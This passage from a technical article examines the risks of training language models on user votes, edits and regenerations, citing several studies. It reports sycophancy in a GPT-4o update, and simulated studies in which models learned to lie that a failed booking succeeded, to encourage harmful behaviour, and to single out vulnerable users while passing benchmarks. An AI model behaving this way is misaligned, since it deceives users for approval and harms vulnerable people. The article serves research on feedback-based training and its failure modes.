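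Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. This shows only that the reward model predicts the reaction it was trained on, not that responses with more Love reactions are better. None of the ten versions had been trained directly for Love, so the correlation may be weaker for a model that has learned to exploit the score. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

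### Star ratings that experts did not share

The reward model could at least predict love reactions. In held-out data, it scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Explicit ratings can contain much less information, as Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) found with eBay user ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*

The site translated product titles from English into Spanish and invited shoppers to rate each translation from one to five stars. Shoppers gave 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. The experts also barely agreed with one another (0.12 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings were an unreliable standard for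 judging the shoppers' ratings.

The researchers then gave three more annotators the easier task of judging whether each of 2,000 shopper ratings was reasonable. These annotators agreed with one another more, at 0.45, and accepted only 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ones and reject the low ones. One title for bean seeds averaged one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that some shoppers had been reacting to the picture, the product or the whole purchase.

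Training on the star ratings produced no measurable improvement. On BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation, the starting model scored 28.38. A model trained on the ratings scored 28.19, and so did one trained on randomized ratings. Imitating only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but imitating a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16. The model improved because it saw product titles, regardless of their ratings. A developer who trains on votes can run the same check by shuffling the votes and training again.

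Feedback from the same site was more useful when shoppers weren't asked for an opinion. Shoppers searched eBay in Spanish, and the site translated the titles of matching products. When a shopper clicked on a product, the researchers rewarded translations that used the words of the original search. The resulting model matched 68% of the search words in its titles, compared with 63% for a model that had imitated all the logged translations. Its BLEU score was also slightly higher (34.52 versus 34.39). The search words recorded what shoppers wanted before they had seen any translation, so the picture and the price couldn't influence them.

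### The GPT-4o update

Training on eBay's ratings did little harm because they were mostly uninformative, but OpenAI's votes contained a consistent preference, which made them more dangerous to train on. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

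In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from that week, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published on May 2, describes several changes, including the new reward based on users' votes and better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

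Suppose, for example, that the original rewards score a candid response 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.15 toward flattery. A developer who tests each change alone will find the candid response still ahead by 0.25. With all three in place, the flattering response leads by 0.05, and training starts to favor flattery.

How much the votes contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it gave no reward weights and no comparison with a version trained without the votes. The vote reward is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there were signs of trouble before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March the company's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations"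 with ChatGPT.

The reasons OpenAI missed the problem are clearer. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The live test was supposed to catch what the fixed prompts missed. It measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a model trained to earn votes will tend to do well in a test that counts votes, whether or not its answers have improved.

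The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because its numbers were favorable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on qualitative evidence even when live tests look good.

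### Accuracy and approval pull apart

OpenAI's live test couldn't reveal a conflict between approval and accuracy because it didn't measure accuracy separately. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both for the same four assistants. All four used GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while remaining respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" assistant was told to validate the user first and disagree very gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" assistant was told to put agreement ahead of facts. The baseline had no added instructions.

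Without any pressure, all four assistants scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions, so the instructions hadn't made any of them noticeably less knowledgeable. Naveed and Fain then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. Under this pressure, the assistants' accuracy varied widely.

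The approval data come from 200 people, who each discussed three policy questions (stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one randomly assigned assistant. Afterward they rated the assistant on five-point scales. The table shows how the other assistants' ratings differed from the objective assistant's, after statistical adjustment.

| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
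|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective assistant 0.52 points less than the baseline. The study asked participants for ratings instead of waiting for volunteers, so selective voting can't explain these differences as it could for votes logged in a product.

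These results don't show that people knowingly prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and no participant saw the assistants give in on TruthfulQA. The instructions also changed the assistants' tone, not just how much they agreed, so participants may have disliked how the objective assistant disagreed more than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could close part of the gap by teaching the model to disagree more kindly.

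The similar ratings of the other three assistants matter as much as the gap. Across those three, accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% to 8.7% with no detectable change in ratings, though with around 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed small differences. If votes behave like these ratings, training on them would push a model away from the objective style and then do little to stop it from becoming far less reliable. The baseline had already moved some way in that direction, agreeing with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks where 50% would be neutral.

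A second experiment gives some support to the view that users know what helps them and that candor isn't worth much if they dislike it. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people write two complaint emails and revise them with an assistant's feedback. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one, but their final emails weren't detectably better. The tasks were fairly easy, though, and a language model did the grading. The emails, which were about headphones and noisy neighbors, also didn't test cases where the user is wrong about something important, when candor is more valuable.

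### Votes that come before the regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for three patterns that could undermine users' own judgment. Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming that neighbors were conspiring against them. It might make moral judgments on the user's behalf, such as declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over personal decisions, for instance by writing romantic messages that users sent word for word. Severe cases of the most common pattern, distorted reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

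The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had voted on from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns received a larger share of thumbs-up votes than average. This held across topics.

The conversations in which harm seemed to have already happened are more revealing. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant, but well below average when it suggested that the user had acted against their own values. Many users in the second group had expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me" about messages the assistant had drafted. Users voted against the harm only when they had noticed it. The employee who gave the refund email a thumbs-up also voted too early.

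This evidence is only observational. Each vote covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating reply. People looking for validation may also give a thumbs-up more readily than others. Still, if users had recognized these patterns and disliked them, the share of thumbs-up should have been lower than average.

Annotators' judgments offered only partial protection. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and had it choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring response didn't change the rate of such answers much. The reward model didn't show the strong preference for disempowering answers that the raw votes suggest, but it didn't correct the behavior either. The language model that graded the answers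 was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Votes may also become less suitable as models improve. The share of these conversations among those with votes rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why, but one possible explanation they give is that better models make fewer basic errors, so fewer votes are about those errors and a larger share come from conversations about users' personal lives. If so, a developer who keeps the same reward weight on votes could get less error correction and more validation each year.

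Sycophancy is concentrated in some of the same areas. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer who monitors only the overall average would miss these higher rates.

### Learning which users to please

An average can hide even more if the model treats users differently. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the approval. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only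 single responses labelled good or bad, the kind of data thumbs votes provide.

In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so after only a few rounds of training.

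The researchers then made just 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% didn't prevent this because their votes constrain only what the chatbot says to them. Suppose users give +1 to what they want to hear and −1 to anything else, and only the 2% want encouragement. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages −0.96, one that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.96, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it wants averages 1.00. In a live test, the harmful version would therefore appear as a small improvement over the one that gives everyone sensible advice.

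The usual safeguards did poorly. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, although it improved the models' benchmark scores. In the booking setting, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

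Williams and colleagues used simulated users in situations where they expected trouble. They also wrote the users' personalities into the prompts, which made the vulnerable ones easy to identify, although the effect persisted when the prompts didn't describe them as gullible. Later work with real people has confirmed parts of their findings. Sharma and colleagues found that some users approve of responses that may harm them, and OpenAI's account describes a vote-based reward that probably made a deployed model more sycophantic. Neither tested whether a model trained on real votes learns to single out vulnerable users. The closest evidence is OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Memory would have this effect if knowing more about people makes it easier to please them.

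### Whether to train on votes at all

After the GPT-4o update, some critics argued that developers shouldn't train on thumbs-up data at all, because a model rewarded for people's approval may find ways to influence them. They considered this worse than a model finding a way to pass a check on a math problem without solving it, since influencing people affects users who never agreed to be part of the training.

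A milder proposal is to use votes only to evaluate finished models, not to train them. But a developer who builds several versions and releases the one with the most thumbs-up is still selecting for approval, only more slowly. OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o was partly this kind of selection.

OpenAI defends the signal by saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is plausible and a good reason to read negative votes, but the response may not be what went wrong. In the simulated booking, the tool had failed, and honestly reporting the failure was the best response available. The shop's employee could downvote a correct email because she thinks a ten-day refund period is too long. On eBay, the annotators mostly rejected the low ratings, and at Meta valid refusals scored badly because users didn't reward them. A model trained to avoid thumbs-down learns to avoid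 giving bad news as well as making mistakes.

Negative votes are therefore more useful as a list of responses to inspect than as labels. In the earlier example, 10,000 responses received 50 thumbs-down votes, and one person could read those 50 responses in a day or two. Responses with a real fault can go into training with a correct label, and a complaint about the refund policy can go to whoever sets it.

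Positive votes are useful for qualities that a user can judge on the spot. Meta's results suggest that tone is one of them, provided the votes have a low weight and something else protects accuracy. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two. The shop could similarly count a thumbs-up only if the refund period in the draft matches the policy. The votes would then help choose between friendly and stiff emails, and a draft with the false promise would get no credit. But this check covers only the refund period, so a draft that states it correctly could still get a thumbs-up by agreeing with the employee that the customer had ruined the boots himself.

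## User edits as the target signal

Users edit a draft because they need the text, so they have a reason to do it well. Developers also learn more from an edit than from a vote. If a user changes "Dear" to "Hi", the developer can see which word she disliked and what she wanted instead, whereas a thumbs-down would show only that something was wrong.

These are good reasons to trust edits, but they apply only to the words the user changed, and the employee did not change the false refund promise. How much harm this causes depends partly on how the developer interprets her edit.

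### Imitation, preference or cost

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the setup that later work builds on. In each round, a user gives an assistant a task $x$, the assistant writes a draft $y$, and the user edits it into $y'$. The assistant should keep the total edit distance between $y$ and $y'$ low across rounds. The distance is zero in a round where the user changes nothing.

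In their framework, PRELUDE, a language model reads the user's past edits and writes a short description of what the user seems to want, such as bullet points. The assistant then adds that description to its prompt for similar tasks, without retraining the model. With GPT-4 simulating the user, their best method cut editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document, and an assistant that looked for a single preference behind all the edits needed more editing on summaries than one that learned nothing.

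Misra and colleagues kept this setup but used a log of edits to retrain the model. They analyzed three ways to do this, each with different assumptions about the user.

*Imitation* makes the edited texts more probable, by maximizing

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

over the $n$ logged edits. It assumes that users finish the job, so that $y'$ is close to what the model should have written in the first place.

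The *preference* reading assumes only that the edited email $y'$ is better than the draft $y$, so $y'$ can still be poor. In the DPO loss, $y'$ is the chosen response and $y$ is the rejected one.

The *cost* reading ignores what the user wrote and counts only how much she changed. The developer trains a model $\hat c(x,y)$ to predict the edit distance for any draft, then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat c(x,y)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

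Using user edits as the target signal assumes that worse drafts receive more editing. Predictions of how much editing a draft will receive may be too low for drafts unlike any in the log, so Misra and colleagues' analysis uses the highest amount of editing consistent with the data.

### What the theorems assume about users

To compare these methods, Misra and colleagues define an ideal model $\pi^*$, the one that minimizes the expected editing cost plus the drift penalty. They then assume that users' edits lean toward this ideal. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, then

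$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

For example, suppose the ideal assistant would open a certain email with "Hi" three times as often as with "Dear". The assumption then requires users to be three times as likely to change "Dear" to "Hi" as the reverse. If it holds, the edited pairs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a lower expected editing cost in place of a higher score, which justifies training on them with DPO. Real users can easily break the assumption. If an employee always changes "Dear" to "Hi" and never the reverse, the two ratios can't match, because the drift penalty stops the ideal assistant from dropping "Dear" altogether.

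They also assume that users turn any draft into the best possible response with probability at least $\gamma$. Even with unlimited data, a model that imitates edits may keep up to $1-\gamma$ of the original model's distance from the ideal. That limit is 20% of the distance when $\gamma$ is 0.8 and 90% when $\gamma$ is 0.1.

Preference training doesn't have this limit, so in theory it is the better choice when users make only small improvements, but the log has to cover the kinds of responses the trained model might produce. The theorem for the cost reading doesn't need the assumption about which way users edit. This reading works best when the original model writes near-ideal drafts fairly often and a simple function can predict how much users will change.

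These results don't rule out the three-day promise in the refund email. The "ideal" model here is the one whose drafts users edit least, so if no employee ever corrects the promise, there is no penalty for it and the ideal model's drafts can still include it.

### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on the summaries and emails from the PRELUDE work. They didn't run the cost method because it was too difficult to implement. A language model played the user and edited drafts to match hidden style preferences. In some training logs this user was thorough and applied every preference, while in others it applied a random few each time. The final test always used the thorough user, across 200 tasks.

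They also tried combining imitation and preference learning in two ways. A *joint objective* adds the imitation and preference losses. *Switching* trains separate models by imitation, by preference and with the joint objective, then chooses among them during use. It favors the model whose outputs have needed the least editing on average so far, but gives extra weight to models it has rarely tried.

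The table gives the edit distance divided by draft length, so 0.54 means about 54 changed words per 100. Lower values are better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough user in log | Summaries, partial user in log | Emails, thorough user in log | Emails, partial user in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
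| Joint objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did much better on summaries when the logged user had been thorough, as the theory predicts. Preference training did about equally well on emails with either user, but on summaries with a thorough user it did worse than no training. Models trained with the preference loss tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetition, but it may still have inflated the edit cost.

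The joint objective was clearly the best on summaries, but it barely helped on emails with a partial user. Switching was never the best method, but it was never far behind. In their worst settings, switching trailed the best method by 0.159 and the joint objective trailed it by 0.161, so the two were effectively tied. The results were broadly the same when a different language model played the test user.

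A developer could reasonably conclude that combining imitation and preference is safer than relying on either alone. The experiment can't show that the resulting texts were more accurate or useful, because it scored every method by edit distance and the hidden preferences concerned style. The simulated users also corrected whatever they were told to care about, which real users don't always do. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4, which simulated their users, directly for edits, it changed even drafts that already matched its preferences, so they added a step that first asked it whether the draft needed any.

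### When one word outweighs sixty

Edit distance usually means Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute and works in any language, but it doesn't account for meaning.

Suppose a 200-word draft email tells a customer "you are eligible for a refund", and an employee inserts "not" before "eligible". This changes 0.5% of the words but reverses the message. In another draft of the same length, she rewrites 60 words to sound friendlier, which changes 30% of the words and may matter little to the customer. Training a model to minimize the share of words changed would penalize the second draft sixty times as much as the first. Training it to imitate the edited emails does little better, since "not" is one word among 201. Preference pairs count each edit as one win for the edited version, regardless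 of how many words changed.

Edit distance works better as a measure of how much work the user did. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to edit drafts of audio description, the narration that describes on-screen action for blind viewers. The drafts were of two quality levels. Across all the drafts, edit distance had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the time participants took. For the better drafts, the correlation was only 0.53, partly because participants changed so little that there was less variation to explain. Edit distance may therefore become a less reliable measure even of effort as an assistant improves.

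The remedy is to judge each change by what it did. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) split edited medical notes into *atomic edits*, each the smallest change that reflects a single intention. A language model then labelled each one, for instance as a factual correction, an omission or a matter of style. The shop could do the same and count any change to a date, an amount or a "not" as serious, however short.

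### Editors keep much of what they are given

Even a user who edits carefully doesn't produce the text she would have written alone. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people work on personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some of the texts themselves. For others, they supplied the details, a language model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves. The researchers then used a style model, which places texts by the same author close together, to compare the texts.

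Editing moved the drafts toward each writer's own style and away from the language model's, by about half a standard deviation each. But the edited texts remained much closer to the language model's style than to the writer's unassisted writing, and they resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled that unassisted writing. Training a model to imitate such edits would therefore mean training it largely on its own style. Preference pairs that compare the draft with the edited version partly avoid this, because text the user left unchanged appears in both.

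The leftover style may not be a problem. The writers rated their edited texts as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft in future. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the style model may have measured features that people don't care about. The study also compared different writing tasks, with invented details, so it may have underestimated how well people recovered their own style. The edits were good enough if the goal is a text that the user is happy to send, but they are incomplete evidence of each person's voice if the developer wants the assistant to learn it.

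User edits are also personal. The edits brought texts closer to the writer's own style than to other people's, and some of one person's changes, such as removing flowery phrases, were the opposite of another's. A single model trained on everyone's edits would average over these preferences, so PRELUDE's approach of keeping separate descriptions of them is a better fit.

### The same draft, edited by different people

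The amount of editing also depends on who does it. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (*Accepted with Minor Revisions*, 2026) asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit scientific abstracts. Some came from papers published at leading conferences, and the others were GPT-4o's versions for the same papers. Editors could earn a bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted the edited abstract.

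When editors didn't know where an abstract came from, they changed about 63 fewer characters in GPT-4o's versions than in the human ones. Editors with doctorates, however, changed GPT-4o's versions more than the human ones. The less experienced editors may have mistaken fluent text for good text, while the experienced ones recognized patterns common in GPT-4o's writing. Across the whole group, editors edited less when they found an abstract more readable.

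A developer who used edit distance as the training signal, with fewer edits counting as better, would conclude that GPT-4o had written better abstracts than the papers' own authors, or worse ones if most of the editors had doctorates. The reviewers saw no clear difference, accepting 73% of the edited human abstracts and 71% of the edited GPT-4o ones.

Editors who knew that a human had written an abstract also changed less of it, 248 characters on average compared with 310 for editors who didn't know. The text was no better in the first case, so the 62-character difference reflects being told the source. For GPT-4o's abstracts, disclosure had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

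Differences between individuals can be larger still. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty may account for some of that range, but physicians' habits probably matter too.

The developer can correct for some of this by comparing each edit with how much that user normally edits. If an employee normally changes 5% of a draft and changes 30% of this one, something about this draft probably bothered her. The same 30% means much less from a colleague who edits every draft heavily. The developer should also keep the interface's label for AI text constant while comparing models. Someone still has to judge the edited texts to determine whether the experienced editors' extra changes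 were improvements.

### Errors that survive the edit

An edit log doesn't record errors that the user doesn't notice. In Do and colleagues' study, one draft included an instruction for viewers of an origami video to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Fixing the error meant changing one number, and only one of 13 editors did so. People did better with obvious faults, such as a description of the wrong kind of fold.

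Even professionals leave errors unedited. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which epocrates summarizes, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, they missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average.

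Review can work much better than that. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the editor has to notice what is missing.

Partial repairs are harder to recognize in a log, since the user has visibly worked on the text. One of Do and colleagues' participants added a missing action to a scene from the film *Tangled*, but kept the draft's vague phrase "the woman" for Rapunzel. For a cooking video, both the better and the worse drafts left out an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included it, as did five of the eight who edited the better draft, but only one of the six who edited the worse one. These groups are small, but the difference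 may mean that people who are busy fixing many faults overlook others. If so, the texts that users edited most may also contain the most remaining errors, and a developer shouldn't assume that they are finished.

Testing users with deliberately worsened drafts also shows how often they miss errors. As an illustration, suppose paid testers correct 40% of the drafts with the wrong refund period. If 10% of ordinary drafts have the wrong period and users catch errors at the same rate, then about 6% of the drafts whose refund period nobody touched are still wrong:

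$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.06$$

A date that the user leaves unchanged when editing an email is only weak evidence that the date is right. The developer can treat the changed passages as labelled and the rest as unlabelled, and can check facts such as the refund period against the policy before training on the edited email.

Changes to the interface can help users catch more errors. Do and colleagues suggest highlighting passages that need checking, or showing the draft only after the user has looked at the source material. An assistant could show the refund policy next to the email and mark the date. When users fix only some of the errors, training on preference pairs is safer than training the model to imitate the edited text, because preference pairs don't present that text as an ideal answer.

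### Edits that the model could not have anticipated

Sometimes the draft was fine, and the user edited it to add information that wasn't in the model's input. Suppose the employee has just spoken to the customer and adds, "As I promised on the phone, we'll include a voucher." The addition is correct, but nothing in the input mentioned a call or a voucher. A model trained to imitate the edited email may learn to make up details like these.

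Jeong and colleagues looked at 30,000 medical appointments where clinicians had edited AI-drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. A clinician making such a change may have seen a recent test result or remembered a conversation that nobody recorded.

No public record of real clinicians' edits exists, so the researchers built an artificial dataset to test the effect of training on such edits. Three small open models wrote hospital summaries from patients' earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited those drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and found all of them reasonable.

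The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited summaries. After training, all three included more of what clinicians had written, but also more claims that the patient's notes didn't support. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The training would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only how well the models' summaries matched the clinicians'.

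The researchers then had GPT-5.5 identify the unsupported edits and undo them before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Experts also compared summaries for only ten hospital stays. In eight, the untrained model's summary was better supported than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

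The filter's labels for supported and unsupported edits agreed with clinicians' judgments 78% of the time on one model's drafts. Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove edits that reflected personal taste, but the filter agreed with experts on only 52% of those labels, and removing those edits lost some of the gains. Filtering out unsupported facts is a safer place for developers to start. They should also check which kinds of edits the filter keeps removing. If employees often add vouchers, giving the assistant access to the voucher records will help more than training.

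Preference pairs would not solve this problem, since they would reward the version with the voucher. If the amount of editing is treated as a penalty instead, the model never sees the voucher sentence, but it is still penalized for omitting something it couldn't know. It might also learn that guessing at such details reduces editing whenever users let the guesses stand.

In the log, these edits look like corrections of omissions, so the developer has to compare each added detail with the model's input. When a user's needs change after the draft, the input may contain no clue to the change. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) tried to predict the changes users would request in real conversations and found some inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained a second model to hold back predictions that were probably wrong. A developer could use a similar model to find edits that no assistant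 could reasonably have anticipated, and give them less weight in training.

### Drafts that users throw away

The worst drafts may never be edited, because the employee closes a hopeless draft and writes her own email. The log then records an unedited draft, which Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues assign an edit cost of zero, the same as a perfect one. When a draft receives little or no editing, PRELUDE's method also stores the preference behind it as a correct guess about the user. Their simulated users always kept the draft, so this problem never arose in their experiments.

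Users discard many AI-written drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts, which the software wrote for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other trials also used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

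Users can sometimes save time by discarding an AI draft and writing their own. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may need longer to edit an AI reply than to write their own. A log of edits therefore mainly covers the drafts that users thought were worth editing.

Suppose users discard 70 of every 100 drafts from model A and 85 of every 100 from model B, and change 20% of the words in the drafts they keep from each. A developer who measures only the edits could conclude that the models are equally good, even though users discard more of model B's drafts.

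| How the log counts a discarded draft | Average cost, model A | Average cost, model B |
|---|---|---|
| As needing no edit (0%) | 6% | 3% |
| Leaves it out | 20% | 20% |
| As a complete rewrite (100%) | 76% | 88% |

If discarded drafts count as zero edits, model B looks twice as good as model A because users reject its drafts more often. Training on this measure would reward drafts that nobody wants to repair. Leaving discarded drafts out hides the difference between the models. Counting them as complete rewrites ranks the models correctly, but would unfairly penalize drafts where most messages needed no reply.

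The developer has to record what happened to each draft, not infer it from a lack of edits. The product can log whether the user sent, copied, deleted, replaced or never opened the draft. A code editor can also check whether accepted code is still there later. Only a draft that the user sent unchanged should count as needing no edit, and even that doesn't prove it was correct. If nobody answered the message, the draft should count neither for nor against the model.

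When a user discards a draft and writes her own reply, the developer can treat the reply as an edit, both training the model to imitate it and pairing it with the draft as preference data. Unlike an edited draft, the reply carries little of the model's style. It still needs to be checked for unsupported facts, since the user may mention details such as a phone call, a voucher or a refund in three days.

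## Regenerations and follow-up messages as the target signal

A user who dislikes a draft can also ask the assistant for another version or write back with the changes she wants. These reactions are common. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected people's conversations with language models, along with their reports of how each one went, and 61.5% of the conversations contained at least one follow-up prompt. But these reactions are hard to interpret, especially a click on "regenerate", which contains no words.

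### What a request for another version can mean

A regeneration sends the same prompt through the model again. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the new response usually differs from the old one. Cloudscape Design System, a set of interface guidelines from Amazon Web Services, describes the feature as a way for users to explore alternative responses. Users also regenerate for other reasons, and the right label for the click depends on the reason.

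| Why the user regenerates | What the developer can conclude about the original | Possible clue in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The response is false, broken or a model refusal | It is probably bad | The user then corrects the model or files a report |
| The user wants another tone or length | It doesn't suit this user, but may suit others | The user keeps a version that differs mainly in style |
| The user is curious | Nothing | The user goes back to the original |
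| The user wants several options, such as names for a product | It may be good | The user copies text from more than one version |
| The user worded the prompt badly | It may be a fair answer to the wrong question | The user soon rewrites the prompt |

There is little public data on how common each reason is. The closest recent evidence is about people rewording their requests. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative design product did this more often with a chat assistant (44.4%) than when they searched a gallery themselves (33.1%). A new query in the gallery meant that the results were irrelevant, while in the chat it mostly meant that the user had seen the assistant's work and wanted to change it, with requests like "make it bluer". A developer who counted every reworded request as a failure would wrongly conclude that the chat assistant was worse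 at finding things. A regenerate click is even harder to interpret because it doesn't include any text about what the user wants.

A practitioner's proposal from tianpan.co (2026) is to ask users after each regeneration why they wanted a new response, offering a few one-click reasons such as "too long" or "factually off". It comes with no data on how many users would answer, but a developer could ask after a small share of regenerations and get at least a rough idea of how often users regenerate because of an error.

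The click is also stronger evidence of dissatisfaction when the interface discards the old version. Suppose a user's current draft is worth 1 to her, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 2. If she can go back, she ends up with the better of the two, which is worth 1.33 on average. She therefore has a reason to regenerate even a decent draft, as long as waiting reduces that value by less than 0.33. If the new version replaces the old one, she can expect only 1, so regenerating would make sense only if her current draft were worth less than that.

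Cloudscape's guidelines describe a design in which the new response replaces the old one. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user named ZhurinovBeket complained that earlier answers had started to disappear after a regeneration. If a product does change in this way, the developer shouldn't pool clicks from before and after the change.

### Three versions and one copy

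Suppose the shop's employee asks the assistant for a reply to a customer whose jacket arrived in the wrong size. The assistant writes a short version. She regenerates and gets a warm version, then regenerates again and gets a formal one. The interface keeps all three, and she goes back and copies the warm one.

| Preference pair | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
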